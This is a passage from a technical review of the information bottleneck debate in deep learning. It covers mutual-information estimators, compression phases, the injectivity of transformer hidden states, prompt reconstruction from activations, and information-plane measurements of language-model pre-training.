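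The true information is one bit in both layers, so the theorem still holds. The network computes its second layer from the exact values of the first, so the binned layers do not form a Markov chain. If each layer passed on only its binned values, the second layer would receive the same number in both cases and the bit would be lost.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed about twenty studies and found further effects of this kind. The number of units in a layer limits the number of cells its activations can fall into. With 30 bins per unit, a layer of two units has 900 cells, so its estimate can't exceed 9.8 bits even when the layer holds all 12 bits. Part of the ordering of layers in the 2017 plots may come from the layers' steadily decreasing widths. In a network whose third hidden layer had 2 units and whose fourth had 12, Schiemer and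 Ye measured less information in the third than in the fourth throughout training.

Geiger concluded more broadly that information planes made with different estimators are not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. In deterministic networks, most of the compression they show is consistent with the representations shrinking towards one point or gathering into clusters. He still considered the plane a useful summary of the representations' geometry.

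### Compression with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement, so each layer received the noisy output of the one before. The mutual information is then finite and the data processing inequality applies. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also stresses that the noise must be intrinsic to the network. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy on MNIST, where a network without noise averaged 50 errors and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 averaged 51.

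They first studied a single tanh unit with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only 3 belonged to the second class. The unit carries 2 bits if the noise leaves all four outputs distinguishable. As the weight grew, the outputs for −3 and −1 merged, which reduced the information to 1.5 bits. The output for 1 later joined them, which reduced it to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the class.

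The noisy version of the 2017 network behaved similarly. With a noise level of 0.005, information in the three-unit layer rose until epoch 28 while the representations spread out. It began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to cluster, and fell further as the saturating units pushed the clusters into opposite corners. Real compression can therefore happen in a noisy network.

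This loss cannot be predicted from the contraction coefficient. For one tanh unit with this noise, the minimum loss guaranteed by the Gaussian bound from the previous section is less than one part in 10⁸⁶⁸⁸ per layer. The layer lost far more because training moved the representations of different inputs so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The information lost depends on which representations training moves together, and here they were mainly those of inputs from the same class.

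Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the same network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which made them less likely to stretch their inputs enough to saturate the units. Compression vanished apart from small early fluctuations, yet accuracy on new patterns was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two of the network's layers were still compressing.

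Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected Saxe and colleagues on the role of saturation by constructing a small network that compressed with leaky ReLU, which never saturates. Saturation can produce clusters, but so can weights that shrink or combine inputs.

### Replies from the defenders

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of the criticism. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they conceded that mutual information in a deterministic network does not measure how complicated a function is. Their remedy was to treat sigmoid outputs as probabilities, or to add a little noise. This is a reasonable way to study which distinctions a layer makes robustly, but it leaves the choice of noise open, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice.

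Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, replaced the bins with a formula from statistical physics for the entropy of very wide layers. They proved the formula for two layers with random Gaussian weights and supported it in other cases with heuristic arguments and numerical checks. It treats each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, with the rotations random and independent. To keep the formula applicable during training, they froze the rotations and let the network learn only the stretches. They trained without noise but still had to assume a small amount of noise when calculating the information.

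According to Geiger's review, Gabrié and colleagues found that information about the input fell during training in networks that mixed linear and ReLU layers, sometimes after a short rise. This supports the defenders against the claim that ReLU networks do not compress. But the fall did not coincide with better performance on new data, and Gabrié and colleagues concluded that the relationship between compression and generalization "remains elusive".

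Chelombiev and colleagues instead let the bins adapt to the activations at each layer and epoch. Geiger reports that some of their ReLU networks compressed, though not on average, and that compression appeared with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Chelombiev's group also found that compression in the final layer correlated with better generalization. Geiger considers this plausible because the final layer outputs a probability for each class. As the predictions become more confident, the outputs concentrate on a few patterns, so the correlation may reflect this confidence more than the removal of irrelevant detail from earlier layers.

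Another reply is that real computers round their numbers. This hardly matters at ordinary precision, as the 12-bit curves show, but some networks store each activation in only a few bits. Rounding then causes a real loss of information, because the next layer receives the rounded value. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen studied such networks in 2021. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) reports that on the 2017 task these networks compressed in their hidden layers with tanh but not with ReLU, and that an 8-bit ReLU network compressed slightly on MNIST.

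Nothnagel and Geiger doubt the numbers, however. Eight units of 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹ joint states, and a reliable estimate of their entropy could require around 10³⁵ samples. Running all 4,096 patterns through the network avoids this problem for the 2017 task, but no one can do the same for images.

Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, defended the compression phase and gave a new bound relating the amount of compression to the time it takes. It also examined infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, where random initial weights make the mutual information finite, and concluded that compression of the input contributes to generalization in these networks. Geiger reports that the same experiments showed no compression phase, although overfitting appeared as a rise in information about the input together with a fall in information about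 the target.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has accepted much of the criticism. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), which reformulates the theory, attributes the compression in the tanh network to randomness added by the measurement. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconsistent because estimation is difficult. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still cites findings both for and against compression in ReLU networks. Other work has moved to different systems; for example, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) studies compression in language models.

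*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) distinguishes a representation that carries little information about the input from a network whose weights have a short description. A simple rule can copy its input perfectly, so a short description does not guarantee that the representation carries little information. The two are related, however, when one measures the information between the training inputs and their representations, because the network that produces those representations learned from the same inputs. This measure is close to the quantity in the earlier bounds on generalization error.

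Nothnagel and Geiger ran the cleanest recent test, training 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. Such a layer can map different inputs to exactly the same output, and its mutual information with the input is finite without binning. This mutual information, I(X;T), equals the layer's entropy H(T), which is at most one bit per unit. Ten thousand test images are enough to estimate this entropy reliably for about ten units. In much wider layers, nearly every image produces a different pattern, so the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, regardless of the true value. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore analyzed narrow layers almost exclusively.

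Compression was common. In a large majority of the experiments, a layer ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than it had at its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, a layer of ten units ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the input, which suggests that it had reduced the images to about one pattern per digit. But the timing differed from the 2017 account. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, information about the input was highest at the first epoch, and in one of them it fell faster than information about the label rose.

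They then varied the strength of weight decay and compared the network's final information about the input with its accuracy on held-out data. If compression helps, their rank correlation should be negative. It was −0.76 for one MNIST design and −0.64 for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but +0.78 for another MNIST design and +0.86 for a network trained on images of clothing. On the 2017 task, it was between 0.50 and 0.60 in all four hidden layers, so networks that kept more information about the input tended to do better, although two of those layers were too wide for fully reliable estimates. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a representation can shrink because it has lost irrelevant detail or because it has lost what the task requires, and I(X;T) alone does not distinguish the two.

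## Language models whose hidden states identify the prompt

The small tanh network kept all 12 bits of its input in every layer, because only an exact coincidence in the weights could give two inputs the same activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the large language models behind most chatbots. In these models, each token position can take in information from earlier positions but not from later ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at that position, called the last-token state.

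Let r(s;θ) be the last-token state that a model with parameters θ computes for the prompt s. Suppose that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s;θ) ≠ r(s′;θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. In other words, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective.

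### Why collisions have probability zero

For two different prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states. The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0. The building blocks of a typical transformer are real-analytic functions of its parameters, which means that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Combining such functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. These sets can be curved, unlike the flat slices of weight space found for the tanh network.

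The remaining step is to find one setting of the parameters for which h is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, one can switch off the layers, so that the last-token state is the embedding of the last token plus a code for its position, and choose embeddings and codes that make the two states differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token from there. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the collision sets for all pairs together still have measure zero, and random initial parameters lie outside these sets with probability 1.

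Training could undo this only by moving a region of parameter settings with positive volume onto the collision set. A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near a point. It is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step, and the probability of a collision is still zero. The argument works for any choice of training batches.

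The proof allows the distance between two states to shrink. Suppose the distance is proportional to a single weight w, and training minimises w²/2 with a step size of 1/2. Each step then halves w. After fifty steps, the distance is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its original value but still not zero.

### Where the proof does not apply

Nikolaou and colleagues note that one can build a model by hand in which different prompts produce the same hidden state. If two tokens have the same embedding, replacing one with the other leaves the state unchanged. The proof also does not cover non-smooth components. A ReLU unit, for example, can erase a difference between negative inputs over a whole region of parameter settings. Many current models use smooth alternatives.

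von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the last-token state at each layer and to a wider class of smooth training methods. He also listed common practices that the proof leaves out, including clipping large gradients and training at low numerical precision. Computers store each parameter as one of finitely many values, so a set of measure zero in the idealised theory can have positive probability in practice. For real models, the theorem is a strong reason to expect few collisions, but it does not rule them out.

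### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in models from six families. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-token states of all pairs of prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was less than 10⁻⁶, and found no collisions at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts for four of the models.

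| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but the states also get longer as layers add to the residual stream, so the growth alone doesn't show that deeper layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided the smallest distances by the average length of the states, the ratios were roughly constant across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. The ratios also showed no trend while he trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch.

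In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave up to 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided.

Long prompts that differ in one early token should be harder to distinguish than most of the pairs in either test. The first test compared randomly sampled texts, which differ in nearly every token, and the second varied only the final token, whose embedding enters the last-token state directly. Consistent with this, von Strauss found that the distance between states per differing token, for the worst 1% of pairs, tends to fall as prompts get longer.

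### Recovering the prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. Once the algorithm has found the first t − 1, it runs the model with each candidate for the next token until one reproduces the observed state. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T|V| trials. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

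On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, SIPIT recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. For Llama, it tried about 270 of the 128,000 possible tokens per position and took about nine minutes per prompt. SIPIT still recovers the correct tokens if errors in the observed states are less than half the distance between the states of any two candidates.

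Anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is therefore in effect handling the user's text. But these recoveries are much weaker evidence about the last-token state than they may seem, because once the earlier tokens are known, each state only has to identify one more token, which takes at most 17 bits for Llama. The theorem implies that a whole prompt can in principle be recovered from the last-token state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work.

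Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where such searches go wrong. They also worked through the prompt one position at a time, using the last layer of GPT-2 small and ten-token prompts. At each position they adjusted a continuous vector until the model's output state matched the target, and only then looked for the nearest real token. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT, which checks a real token at every step, recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster.

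The errors fell mostly on common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small inaccuracy leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, although they are harder to guess from context. SIPIT recovered the same words without error, so the mistakes come from the search method.

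The search also got harder along the prompt, with the first token converging fastest and the typical mismatch increasing at each later position. If every token had the same independent chance of success, errors would compound, and a 97.5% success rate on ten-token prompts would imply about 60% on two-hundred-token prompts. This study used only the last layer, but Nikolaou and colleagues timed SIPIT at different depths on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first, even though checking a candidate at a deeper layer means running more of the model.

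### No loss for contraction to predict

If the final last-token state identifies the prompt, so does the whole residual stream at every earlier layer. The model computes the final state from that stream, so two prompts with the same stream would also end with the same final state. Hence H(X|T_ℓ) = 0 at each layer ℓ, and for any feature Y of the prompt

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T₁) = … = I(Y;T_L).

The data processing inequality holds with equality at every layer, and each layer's contraction coefficient is 1. In the idealised model, every layer preserves all the information about the prompt's language, its topic and a spelling mistake in its third word. The same is true of an untrained model with random weights, so injectivity cannot explain why a trained model would keep one feature and drop another.

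The last-token state can gain information about the prompt from layer to layer, because attention also draws on other positions and the last-token states alone therefore do not form a Markov chain. Before any attention layer, the state contains information only about the last token, which is at most 15.6 bits in GPT-2. In the idealised theory, a single attention layer is enough to raise this to the information in the entire prompt.

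*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities for the next token, which also identify the prompt in the idealised model. Information is definitely lost when the model randomly draws one token from these probabilities, because a single GPT-2 token can carry at most 15.6 bits.

Any information loss measured inside the network must therefore come from rounding, added noise, or a decoder that cannot recover all the information. The same applies to the compression that researchers report in language-model pre-training, which the next section covers.

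### Counting the states that a computer can store

Rounding breaks the theorem's assumptions, and for long prompts it makes some collisions certain. The last-token state of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and specifying 1,024 arbitrary tokens takes

1,024 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15,990 bits.

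There are about 2³⁷⁰⁰ full-length prompts for every available state, so almost all full-length prompts must share a state with another prompt. Collisions become unavoidable once prompts reach 787 tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general form of this limit for a vector that a model receives as input:

number of tokens ≤ (dimensions × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size).

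*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a related count to show that prompts of a fixed length can produce only finitely many different outputs at finite precision.

The limit depends on the numerical precision and on the length of prompt a model accepts. At 32 bits per number, a GPT-2 state has room for 1,573 arbitrary tokens, more than the model accepts, so counting alone does not show that any two prompts must share a state. A Llama-3.1-8B state has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each have room for about 3,860 tokens. The model accepts roughly 128,000, so some prompts must share a state.

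Nearly all of these arbitrary prompts are gibberish, however, and ordinary text is far more predictable. If it carried 5 bits per token, 1,024 tokens would need about 5,100 bits, which would fit in the 12,288 bits of a single GPT-2 state at 16-bit precision. The residual stream as a whole has 12,288 bits for every token, so the count does not force any two prompts to share the same residual stream values. Equality in the data processing inequality can therefore still hold after 16-bit rounding, even though the last-token state cannot identify every long prompt.

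### Collisions after rounding

How coarse can the rounding be before prompts collide? Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts. Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ moves a state by at most √d δ/2. Two states can meet only if their combined movement covers the distance between them, so von Strauss concludes that no collision can occur if

δ < m/√d.

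He then rounded the stored last-token states of several models, using evenly spaced levels across each layer's full range of values. With 8 bits per number, he found no collisions in any model. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers, where his safety condition also failed. A few extreme values can stretch the range and make the levels coarser for the other coordinates, so a better rounding scheme might avoid some of these collisions.

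This rounding affected only the measurement, like the bins in the tanh dispute, so a model that actually computed with 4-bit activations could behave differently. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, storing them at 4 or 8 bits, and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the function a model computes, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of states the model can produce.

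### Different but too close together

Different prompts can produce different hidden states that are too close to tell apart once noise is added. Suppose a network stores a prompt, given as a string of bits, as the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1. Each prompt gets its own number, so the map is injective, but the fiftieth bit changes that number by less than 10⁻¹⁵. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves only about 4.6 bits of information, however long the prompt is, and they mostly concern its first few bits.

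Transformers can have a similar problem. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a long enough prompt once more changes the last-token state by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, suppose a simplified attention head averages over all positions, and the prompt is a 0 followed by n ones. The average is n/(n + 1), which is 0.98039 for 50 ones and 0.98077 for 51. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, both round to 0.98047.

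In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues compared the states for two strings of ones, one a single digit longer than the other. At about 50 digits, the states were nearly as close as machine precision allows. Putting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. Their theorem is compatible with injectivity, because the distance can be positive at every length and still approach zero as the length grows. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) distinguishes this effect of length from rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become alike with depth. Rank collapse is a much stronger condition and hardly occurs outside linear models.

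A model cannot use a difference that disappears in rounding, and it may fail well before the difference disappears. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when they hinted that the answer might not be a one.

States far enough apart to remain distinct after rounding can still be hard to decode. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct a text from its last-token state alone, with a limit of roughly 24 hours on one H100 chip. The table gives the share of tokens the decoders recovered.

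| Tokens in the text | Llama 1B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 | 5.3% | 5.6% |

The 1B model's state has more than enough space for sixteen Llama tokens, which need at most 272 bits, since it has 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision. Badger also compared small transformers of the same size on texts of 512 tokens. A decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a model trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 34% from a model trained to reproduce its input. Badger explains that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the model store the rest in an accessible form.

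Badger describes the language models' states as containing little information about the input, which in the terms used here means little *usable* information. He accepts that different texts in a finite collection almost certainly get different states, and a better decoder might recover more.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a single vector can hold in readable form. They kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and optimised one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. This worked with at least 99% accuracy for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, about 40% of the limit found by counting the vector's possible values. For random words the maximum was 792 tokens, because the model could not use its knowledge of English to predict them.

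Accessibility also varies with depth. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained language models to reconstruct texts from activations at six layers of Llama-3.1-8B and six of Mistral-Small-24B. The gist and the details were generally easier to recover from middle and late layers than from early ones, although the best layer depended on the kind of text. As in the XOR example, accessibility can change while mutual information stays the same.

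Storing features takes even more dimensions if the decoder must be linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a representation that must encode m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder needs only a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and on the order of k² log m is enough. With ten times as many active features, a nonlinear decoder needs roughly ten times as many dimensions, while a linear decoder needs closer to a hundred times as many.

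## Language-model pre-training measured as compression

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Henry Conklin and colleagues argue that pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is lossy compression, although compression seems impossible if every prompt leaves a different hidden state. On their account, a model learns by keeping what helps it predict text and discarding the rest, much as an MP3 file saves space by dropping frequencies that people can't hear. They report the same two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had claimed for their small tanh network, a rise in information about the input followed by a long decline.

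### The soft-entropy estimator

The binning method of 2017 takes too much memory for a large model. The largest model that Conklin and colleagues followed through training has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers per token. A text of 512 tokens therefore produces 168 million numbers, and 50 bins for each would make 8.4 billion. They use a cheaper estimator from Conklin's earlier work, which has five steps:

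1. Rescale each hidden state to length 1. It becomes a point on a sphere, and only its direction counts.
2. Pick 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. For each state, give every reference point a weight proportional to exp(c/ε), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two and ε is a temperature. The 100 weights add up to 1.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample and take the entropy of the result. Dividing by log 100 puts it between 0 and 1.
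5. Repeat step 4 for only those states that share a label, such as all states at the word "the". Average these entropies over the labels, in proportion to how often each label occurs, and subtract the average from the entropy in step 4.

The difference is the estimate of I(X;Z), where X is the label and Z the hidden state. Conklin and colleagues then average this estimate over all layers. Ideally X would be the entire preceding text, but long passages almost never recur, so step 5 would have nothing to average. They therefore use the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, as X. The output label Y is the same number of tokens after the current one. They call the estimate of I(X;Z) *complexity* and the estimate of I(Y;Z) *expressivity*.

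The procedure is equivalent to a noisy channel that draws one reference point J at random, using the weights from step 3 as probabilities. The estimate for a layer is exactly I(X;J)/log 100. By the data processing inequality, I(X;J) is at most I(X;Z), so within the sample the estimate can only err by being too low. I(X;J) also cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, while specifying a single GPT-2 token can take 15.6 bits.

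The temperature sets how noisy this channel is. Conklin and colleagues tie it to the number of dimensions d, so that they can compare models of different widths:

ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln 100).

For 5,120 dimensions, this is about 0.0046. At this setting, a typical state puts roughly half its weight on the nearest reference point and spreads the rest over the others.

### Two phases, at some sizes

Such a study needs intermediate versions of a model, which few developers publish. Conklin and colleagues mainly used the OLMo2 family, whose intermediate versions are public, and measured each version on 10,000 texts from C4, a large crawl of the web. They plotted complexity and expressivity in the information plane. They took the line where the two are equal as the bound on compression, and they call the ratio of expressivity to complexity *optimality*.

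In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rises early in training. As the prediction loss begins to level off, complexity starts to fall while expressivity holds steady, and the model moves towards the line. This second phase takes up most of pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model follows a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completes the first phase but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the line. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two phases also appear with 50 reference points instead of 100, and on two other collections of text.

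Size is only part of the explanation. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and OLMo2 1B trained on 4 trillion. Within the Pythia family, the 1.4B model goes through both phases, while the 6.9B model is still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, and that Pythia 6.9B has not trained for long enough. Both explanations are plausible, but together they can fit almost any combination of size and outcome, and the study follows only eight models through training.

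Conklin and colleagues also measured 75 finished models with public weights. These cluster near the same part of the line. The highest complexity for single tokens was 0.15, which is about one bit when averaged over the layers.

### What kinds of information remain

By the chain rule, subtracting the estimate for single tokens from the estimate for two-token labels gives how much the previous token adds to the current one, and the same method works for longer contexts. In the OLMo2 models, most of the measured entropy relates to the last four tokens. In the 1B model, a larger share relates to the current token, and a smaller share to context, than in the larger models. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the remaining entropy reflects more distant context. But some of it must come from the estimator, which spreads even a single state's weight over several reference points and so gives that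 state some entropy.

The effect of training also depends on context length. With single tokens as labels, complexity falls while expressivity holds steady, but with three or four tokens both fall. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the text before and after a given point coming from nearly the same distribution, so that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

They then compared these measurements with the average scores of 47 models from six families on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. In addition to complexity and expressivity, they measured preference information, using pairs of replies to the same prompt, with each reply labelled as the one human raters preferred or the one they rejected.

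| Measurement | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Complexity, single tokens | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, single tokens | 0.08 |
| Optimality, single tokens | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models that kept a larger share of information about context, and a smaller share about the current token, also tended to score higher. Optimality did not predict how well a model follows precise instructions (0.07), whereas preference information did to some extent (0.39). Llama models consistently had more preference information after being trained to give helpful replies, but among Gemma models this was clear only for the newest release.

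The correlation of 0.76 is striking for a measurement that doesn't use the benchmarks, but we can infer less from it about what causes good performance. Models in a family share data and design, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent cases. As Conklin and colleagues point out, the raters' preferred replies were also often the more correct ones, so a model that separates preferred from rejected replies may just be separating right answers from wrong ones.

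### How close to optimal?

The line of equal complexity and expressivity is a loose bound. If a state depends on the text only through X, then Z → X → Y is a Markov chain, and the ordinary data processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). The strong inequality gives

I(Y;Z) ≤ η(P) I(X;Z),

where η(P) is the contraction coefficient of the channel from X to Y. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Then η(P) = 0.64, no representation can reach an optimality above 0.64, and a model that scored 0.6 would be doing nearly as well as possible. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true frontier may lie below their line. They could compute it only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and otherwise assumed that it follows the line until it saturates. The ratio can still rank models measured on the same text, but its distance from 1 does not show how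 far a model is from the best possible compression.

For short labels, the line is not strictly a bound. A hidden state depends on the whole preceding text, so the Markov chain Z → X → Y does not hold when X is only the current token. In a text that alternates between two words chosen at random, a state could store the previous word, which is also the next one, and nothing about the current word. Its complexity would then be zero and its expressivity as high as possible.

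Rare labels cause a different problem. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred once, each label would match a single state, whether the label came before or after the current token. The two conditional entropies would then be the same average over the same states, so optimality would equal 1 for any model, trained or not. Four-token sequences in real text are rare enough to make this a concern, and some of the estimates cross the line. Conklin and colleagues treat them as noisy for this reason and rely more on shorter labels. But the same effect may explain part of their finding that models compress longer contexts more optimally. It can't by itself explain the change over training, because every version of a model reads the same texts.

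### Distinct states and measured compression

The injectivity theorem is about whether two states differ at all, while the soft-entropy estimator measures how states are spread out at one fixed resolution. Moving a state by a millionth of its length changes its weights by only a few millionths, so the estimator can fail to distinguish two prompts whose states differ.

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. The prompt is one of four equally likely objects (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square), and the next token depends only on the colour. The hidden state is a point on a circle with four reference points, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The temperature is 0.25. Early in training, the four objects sit at those angles, in the order listed. Later, the red circle is at 1°, the red square at −1°, the blue circle at 181° and the blue square at 179°.

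| Arrangement | True information about the prompt | Complexity | Expressivity | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 2 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.87 bits | 0.50 |
| Clustered by colour | 2 bits | 0.96 bits | 0.96 bits | 1.00 |

The estimator shows a textbook compression phase, in which complexity nearly halves, expressivity rises slightly, and the representation reaches the line. Yet all four states remain distinct, so the exact angle still identifies the object. The shape still contributes its full bit, but the estimator detects only about 0.0001 bits of it.

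With 360 reference points, one per degree, and a temperature of 0.00001, the estimate would be 2 bits and optimality would be 0.50 for both arrangements. The compression phase would disappear, as it did in the tanh network when researchers used fine enough bins.

The coarse estimate still indicates which distinctions would survive noise. In the clustered arrangement, a few degrees of noise would destroy the shape and leave the colour almost untouched. A later layer could recover the shape only by magnifying a difference of two degrees. The compression that Conklin and colleagues measured is therefore evidence about which distinctions a model keeps large, but it is not evidence that the model has discarded the others.

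Even as a measure of spread, the estimate depends on the choice of coordinates. Adding the same large vector to every state would make the states point in nearly the same direction, so the measured information would drop sharply. But no information would be lost, because a later layer could subtract the vector.

### Studies that look layer by layer

Conklin and colleagues average over layers, so their results describe changes over training much better than differences across depth. If the early layers gained information and the late layers lost the same amount, the average would not change.

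In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion parameters and estimated how much information each layer's last-token state carries about the next token. In most cases, this information rises through the early and middle layers, peaks before the last layer and then falls. Their clearest example is GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task. Each sequence advances by a constant step, wrapping around at some number K, with random digits mixed in, and the model must predict the last term. They trained the model with K = 13. The accuracies below come from stopping the model after the given layer.

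| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, K = 13 | Accuracy, other K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93% | 50% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold what generalizes and that the last layers shift toward memorization. The modest fall in accuracy for other values of K fits this interpretation. The fall in estimated information, however, cannot be a loss of information about the answer. K = 13 has 13 equally likely answers, so by Fano's inequality the 93% accuracy at the last layer requires at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer. The 53% accuracy at layer 10 requires only 1.0 bit. The required minimum thus triples over the last two layers, while the estimate drops by a factor of 14.

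The estimator is again coarse. It compares the states of many texts pair by pair and assigns each pair a similarity of exp(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two states after each is rescaled to length 1. Identical states get a similarity of 1, and even perpendicular ones get 0.37. The estimator then computes its estimate from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. If the final states all point in roughly the same direction, the estimate will be close to zero, even if their small differences reliably encode the answer.

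In Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, the phases come from the measurement itself. Their method, FlowNIB, takes the states of a fine-tuned model and trains a small extra network on each layer to maximize

α I(X;Z) + (1 − α) I(Z;Y),

using neural estimates of both terms. The weight α starts at 1 and decreases to 0 in fixed steps, so the extra network first has to retain the input and later only has to predict the label. An expansion followed by compression is what this schedule asks for. When Kowsher and colleagues changed the step size, the path changed with it. Large steps produced rapid compression, and very small ones left the representation almost static.

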